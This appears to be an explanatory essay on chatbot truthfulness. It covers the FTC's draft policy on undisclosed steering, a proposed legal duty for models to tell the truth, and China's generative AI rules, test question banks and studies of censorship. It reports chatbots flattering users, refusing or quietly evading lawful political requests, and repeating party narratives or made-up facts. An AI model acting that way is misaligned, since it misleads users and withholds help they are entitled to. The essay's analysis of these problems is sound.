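The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the idea that dealing with bias makes a system less accurate. Dealing with bias sometimes makes a system less accurate, but not always. Even the hiring tool's "unsteered" answer depends on someone's choice of label, because it is a prediction of whatever the developer used as the label.

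### A chatbot trained not to flatter

A user shows a chatbot a poem, says they love it and asks whether it is good. The developer has trained the chatbot not to flatter people. Has the developer steered the answer away from the user's objective?

The unsteered answer could be whatever a model would produce after learning only to predict text, but such a model imitates what people write, including their superstitions about broken mirrors. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF object in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that a model at this stage doesn't reflect ground truth and needs further training. The law firm ZwillGen similarly argues in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that the FTC misunderstands how developers build AI systems.

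Another candidate is the model that users rate most highly, but that model may flatter them, as OpenAI found in April 2025. So if a developer removes its own influence, the training text or the raters still shape the model, and neither is a measure of accuracy.

When questions have an answer key, it is fairly easy to tell which version is better. For instance, an instruction to put accuracy first helped GPT-5.4-mini resist Naveed and Fain's simulated user. That instruction was steering in the ordinary sense, and it made the model more accurate. Whether the FTC would count it depends on what users expect, and they presumably expect a correct answer even if they don't like it.

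The poem has no correct assessment to check feedback against, and a harsh review isn't more accurate than praise just because it is less pleasant. Naveed and Fain found that feedback becomes more positive when users say they like a poem, which shows flattery but not how good the poem is.

The FTC's theory applies better to a chatbot that flatters users than to one trained not to. A company that rewards its model for keeping users pleased, while advertising it as an expert adviser, is pursuing an aim that many users don't know about. The FTC's general wording seems broad enough to cover this, but the examples Sayyed lists from the draft concern equity, disparate impact and "left-wing ideology".

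### Broken promises and false answers

The best argument for the draft is that consumers can't detect steering themselves. If a chatbot recommends a hotel because the hotel's owner paid the developer, the user sees a plausible recommendation and has no reason to doubt it. Sayyed criticises most of the draft, but agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know about aims like this. He also supports the FTC's position that motive doesn't matter and that small print is no excuse. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, also treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue. But it faults the FTC for looking mainly at what developers do on purpose.

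In the hotel case, the FTC would only have to prove that the payment influenced the recommendation and that the company hid this. It wouldn't need to decide which hotel was best. Supporters can therefore answer that the agency would be judging what a company promised, not what is true.

That answer fails once the FTC reads every slogan as a promise of the best possible output. To prove that a company broke such a promise, the agency has to say what the best output was. Sayyed argues that there is no best output for a question about a marriage or for a persuasive essay. He also doubts that the slogans make this promise. The FTC has traditionally treated vague boasts as "puffery" that no reasonable customer takes literally, and "like an expert in your pocket" sounds like one. The figure on unchecked answers shows that people rely on chatbots, but not what they believe about how developers train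 them. A survey could measure those beliefs, but the FTC doesn't appear to have done one.

The FTC's evidence that companies secretly distort facts is even weaker. According to Sayyed, it rests mainly on one news article about an Anthropic employee's remarks. He thinks an agency that makes advertisers substantiate their claims should meet a similar standard.

Digital rights and civil rights groups mostly wanted the FTC to drop the draft. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, wrote that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". The ACLU (2026) objected on First Amendment grounds, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations urged the agency to withdraw the draft.

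Their fear is easier to understand given the CDC's rewritten page on autism. A developer that trains its chatbot to say that studies have found no link between vaccines and autism departs from a federal agency's position, perhaps without disclosing it. An FTC that shared the health secretary's views could call this undisclosed steering. Nothing suggests that the FTC plans such a case, but the draft's wording wouldn't clearly prevent one. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the final policy should advance "President Donald Trump's goal" of American dominance in AI, which won't reassure people who want the FTC to be neutral.

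The FTC's examples make this worse, because the agency exempts some safety refusals but condemns changes made for equity, even though users don't get what they asked for in either case. Sayyed argues that the agency needs evidence that consumers expect the refusals but not the equity changes. Without it, people may suspect the agency of using deception law to control political content, and a court might strike down the policy for that reason.

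He proposes fixing the theory by limiting it to things an investigator can verify, such as whether the system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided off-limits data. The narrower theory would still cover the hotel but would exclude most disputes over whether a chatbot's account of history is fair. The administration may consider that exclusion a defect.

### A legal duty to tell the truth

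Under the FTC's draft, a developer could sell a chatbot that is often wrong, as long as it didn't exaggerate the chatbot's accuracy or hide its aims. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the University of Oxford proposed a stricter standard in *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024). They were concerned about "careless speech", their term for plausible, confident answers that contain errors, misleading references or biased information. One such answer may do little harm, but they feared that millions would gradually degrade science, education and public knowledge.

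The three authors looked for an existing duty of truth in European human rights law and in EU rules on AI, online platforms and product liability. They found only limited duties that apply to particular sectors. They drew on precedents including a 2013 German ruling about Google's autocomplete, which had added "Scientology" and "fraud" to a businessman's name. The court decided that Google didn't have to check every suggestion in advance, but could be liable if it failed to act after someone notified it of an unlawful one.

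At least one American court has been more lenient. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in a Georgia court in 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned users that it could be wrong.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell want developers to have a duty to reduce careless speech and to align their models with truth through open, democratic processes. The table compares their proposal with the FTC's.

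| | FTC draft | Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must avoid | Undisclosed steering toward an unexpected aim | Careless speech, whatever its cause |
| Made-up answers | Mostly exempt | A main target |
| Clear disclosure | Can remove liability | Doesn't replace the duty to improve the model |
| Contested questions | No clear rule | The model should show uncertainty and the range of views |
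| Who enforces it | The FTC, subject to the courts | Regulators and courts, once legislators create the duty |

Both proposals start from the observation that people take a fluent answer as a serious attempt at the truth. Both also hold developers responsible for their designs, whether or not they meant to mislead anyone. They differ most over a model that nobody corrects. The FTC treats a developer's intervention as the likely source of distortion. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that text that is merely plausible is already careless, and that the developer has to intervene to make the model truthful. What is known about training supports their view, as the flattering chatbot illustrates.

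They also treat contested questions better, because an answer that presents one view as settled can count as careless even if each sentence is accurate. Someone must still decide which questions are contested. An open process might be harder for one official to capture than a federal agency, but it could be slow, and a majority of participants can be wrong about vaccines.

Enforcement is the less developed part of their plan. The EU's proposed AI liability directive, one of the laws they examined, would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Under either proposal, a developer accused of misleading people could defend its model before a judge. But many would probably change the model long before that, and users wouldn't necessarily find out which answers had changed.

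## China's rules on what chatbots may say

Since August 2023, Chinese law has required companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public to take steps to make the answers accurate. The companies must also uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, democracy and honesty. A company can't easily meet both requirements when an accurate answer would embarrass the Communist Party.

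### From a ban on errors to a duty to try

The first version of the rules was stricter about truth. The Chinese central government's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), released that April, required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate". No developer could have met this requirement literally, because every language model generates some false statements.

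The Chinese central government issued the final rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in July. They require only "effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability. The draft banned "false information", while the final text, in translation, bans "fake and harmful information", which suggests that it doesn't ban harmless mistakes.

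The political rules remained outright prohibitions. A chatbot must not produce content that incites subversion, harms "the nation's image", or undermines national unity and social stability. The Measures contain no exception for true statements, although a true statement could do any of these things.

A company is legally responsible for what its chatbot writes, as if it had produced the text itself. If the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The rules don't apply to models that a company or university uses without offering them to the mainland public. Regulators punish violations of the Measures partly under the Cybersecurity Law. An amended version of that law took effect on 1 January 2026, with higher fines and its first article on AI.

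The government's stated aims are to promote the healthy development of AI, preserve national security and the public interest, and protect people's rights. Much of what the rules say fits those aims, since they also cover privacy, discrimination, terrorism and intellectual property, which other governments regulate too. C-Eval's developers, who built a Chinese benchmark, reasonably complain that English-language tests favour knowledge of the places that produce them.

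### Three banks of questions

In February 2024, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards turned the Measures into a test, published as TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024) and numbered TC260-003. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. This standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but it is meant to support the registration that public chatbots need. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the national standard.

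The standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest concern business conduct, personal rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Assessors draw questions from three banks:

| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
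| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The third bank of test questions prevents a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything political. The bank must cover China's political system, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", and a model may refuse no more than 15 of 300 sampled questions. If a question concerns an episode that reflects badly on the party, a refusal counts toward the 15, and a frank answer may count as harming the national image. The standard therefore gives developers a reason to have their models repeat the party's account, which avoids both problems.

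The rules set no minimum score for accuracy. They require developers to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", and assessors check the company's technical documents for measures that do this. Mainstream perception is a tolerable standard for facts such as the boiling point of water, but mainstream perception of the Communist Party's history depends heavily on what the government lets schools and newspapers say.

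The standard also restricts training data. Developers must reject any data source if more than 5% of the content they sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that includes all the political risks. They then filter what remains, and the reference method for this calls for at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

Some Chinese benchmarks also give higher scores for following the official line. According to the China Media Project (2025), C-Eval and a similar test, CMMLU, reflect a consensus on how a model should "correctly discuss China's political system". The tests otherwise look like ordinary tests of knowledge, and developers including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team have advertised scores in the 80s or 90s on them.

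### Refusals, evasions and false answers

For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They questioned most of the models in 100 separate conversations each. Research centres at Stanford funded the work. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages, and events that Chinese censors had removed posts about from social media. An answer counted as accurate only if it contained certain key facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist who was arrested.

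When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, while the American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. Models that refused more often didn't necessarily give more inaccurate answers. BaiChuan refused most often, at 60%, but only about 8% of its responses were completely inaccurate, within the American models' range of 6% to 10%. DeepSeek refused 36% of the time, and about 22% of its responses were completely inaccurate.

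Some of these inaccurate answers challenged the question. Others left out the main point, as when an account of internet regulation didn't mention censorship. A few were made up, including one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. That may have been an ordinary hallucination by a model trained on very little text about him, although censorship could be why there was so little.

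The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so differences in overall quality don't fully explain it. ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models, and the version tested was released before the Measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but it is only one model, and its academic origins might also explain its openness. Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that regulation is the cause.

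In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the names of the cities and the government. This design needed no answer key. The table shows the share of English requests that each group of four models refused.

| Setting of the request | Chinese models | US models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
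| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

When a user asked for help organising a petition in a Canadian city, the Chinese model Kimi gave a practical plan. It declined the same request for Chinese cities and recommended official channels instead. Across all three settings, the Chinese models refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 42% of requests to criticise it. Earlier research found that censors of Chinese social media similarly tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that might lead to collective action.

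The American models' 23% shows that caution about China isn't unique to Chinese developers. Liu and colleagues also found that counting refusals can miss many evasive answers. When they repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models evaded 23% of the political requests without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English.

### What the US government measured

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that three DeepSeek models had repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as four American models. For the newest of the three, DeepSeek V3.1, the rate was 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The US government now also reserves the right to test the models it buys for bias.

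CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a larger set of questions. It found that the model agreed, on average, with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI scored the answers against its own list of those talking points, so the score measures agreement with the party rather than how many answers were false. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, it published figures on ability and cost but no censorship score.

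CAISI isn't a neutral party. Trump's AI plan required it to evaluate Chinese models, and when the DeepSeek results came out, the commerce secretary said they showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But the academic studies, which used different questions, found a difference in the same direction.

The best evidence on the newest models comes from Vals AI, a company that tests models. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of questions. DeepSeek's latest model still often refused to answer. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead, as one would expect if developers were trying to pass the third question bank. They could also be blunt. When asked in English whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes".

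Ozerov's measure includes opinions and uses a "Western liberal-democratic perspective" to assess favourable descriptions of the government, so a high score doesn't show that a model said anything false. Results from a benchmark by Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, don't show falsehood either. On that benchmark, models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers on only 17% to 41% of 967 sensitive topics, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026).

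In most of these tests, chatbots gave answers closer to the party's position in Chinese than in English. *Controlling information in the age of AI* found almost identical answers in four languages, but it used only about 100 prompts on three chatbots.

A chatbot's answers can depend on the language of the question even if nobody has censored the model. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 64,000 extra examples of text scripted by the Chinese state. The original model's answer described China as an autocracy, and the retrained model's answer described it as democratic. The researchers also compared commercial models' answers in the two languages. Claude Sonnet's Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time. Beijing doesn't regulate Claude's developer, Anthropic, but it strongly influences what people publish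 in Chinese, and developers everywhere train models on that text.

### Downloaded models and ordinary tasks

Many Chinese models are free to download, and nobody outside China has to apply the Measures to them. Whether a downloaded model is still restricted depends on where the developer put the restrictions. A downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model doesn't include the filter on DeepSeek's website, but it keeps restrictions learned in training, because they are stored in its parameters.

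There is good evidence that some Chinese chatbots avoid politically sensitive topics. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen, which people have downloaded more than three billion times, doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests. Companies including Airbnb and Uber use Qwen. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report that calls for an American alternative, found that US companies use Chinese models widely but much of this use is hard to track.

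Developers can remove the restrictions, but removing them completely is difficult. In February 2025 Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer censored questions, and said the model reasoned as well as before. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen agreed with Beijing less often, though the original's views still sometimes appeared in their answers. In tests for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the party's guidance.

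China's political restrictions do not seem to affect most ordinary work. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a mathematics test on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. CAISI put DeepSeek's model about eight months behind the best American models overall, but nothing suggests that the restrictions caused the lag. Chinese models agreed with Beijing less often when Ozerov ran them inside software for coding agents.

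The exceptions are hard to predict. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong. Ozerov found that some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China when doing routine tasks. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies found that, when asked about other countries' politics and human rights, Kimi switched to the party's messages in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. A student who asks about minorities in another country may not realise that the answer describes China's policy.

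### Why this isn't an honest disagreement

Some questions about China are contested. Whether Taiwan is part of China depends on law, history and values, and nobody knows exactly how many people died when the army cleared protesters from Beijing in June 1989. An answer can leave these questions open without concealing anything.

But it is well documented that soldiers killed civilians in Beijing that June. In an official report later that month, the city's mayor, Chen Xitong, put the number of civilian dead at more than 200. Other estimates are much higher, and people can disagree about them in good faith. A chatbot that won't discuss the killings at all withholds information that Chinese officials once published.

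The petition experiment is even harder to explain as a disagreement about facts, because the request contains no disputed fact. Kimi could evidently explain how to organise a petition, since it did so for Canada.

Unlike people in an honest dispute, such as the two surveyors, the Chinese state has no reason to want more evidence about 1989, because it could only weaken the state's account. A more capable model doesn't help, since if it can produce more information about 1989, its developer has more to suppress.

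The Chinese state's power over other speakers also makes a chatbot's answers harder to check. The same rules bind every public chatbot in China, and the Measures provide for blocking foreign services that don't comply. By contrast, when the CDC rewrote its page on autism, American paediatricians contradicted it almost at once, and a chatbot could report both positions. When Musk had Grok's instructions changed, users could compare its answers with those of other chatbots. Users who get a refusal can at least tell that something is missing, but a fluent official answer may give them no reason to look further.
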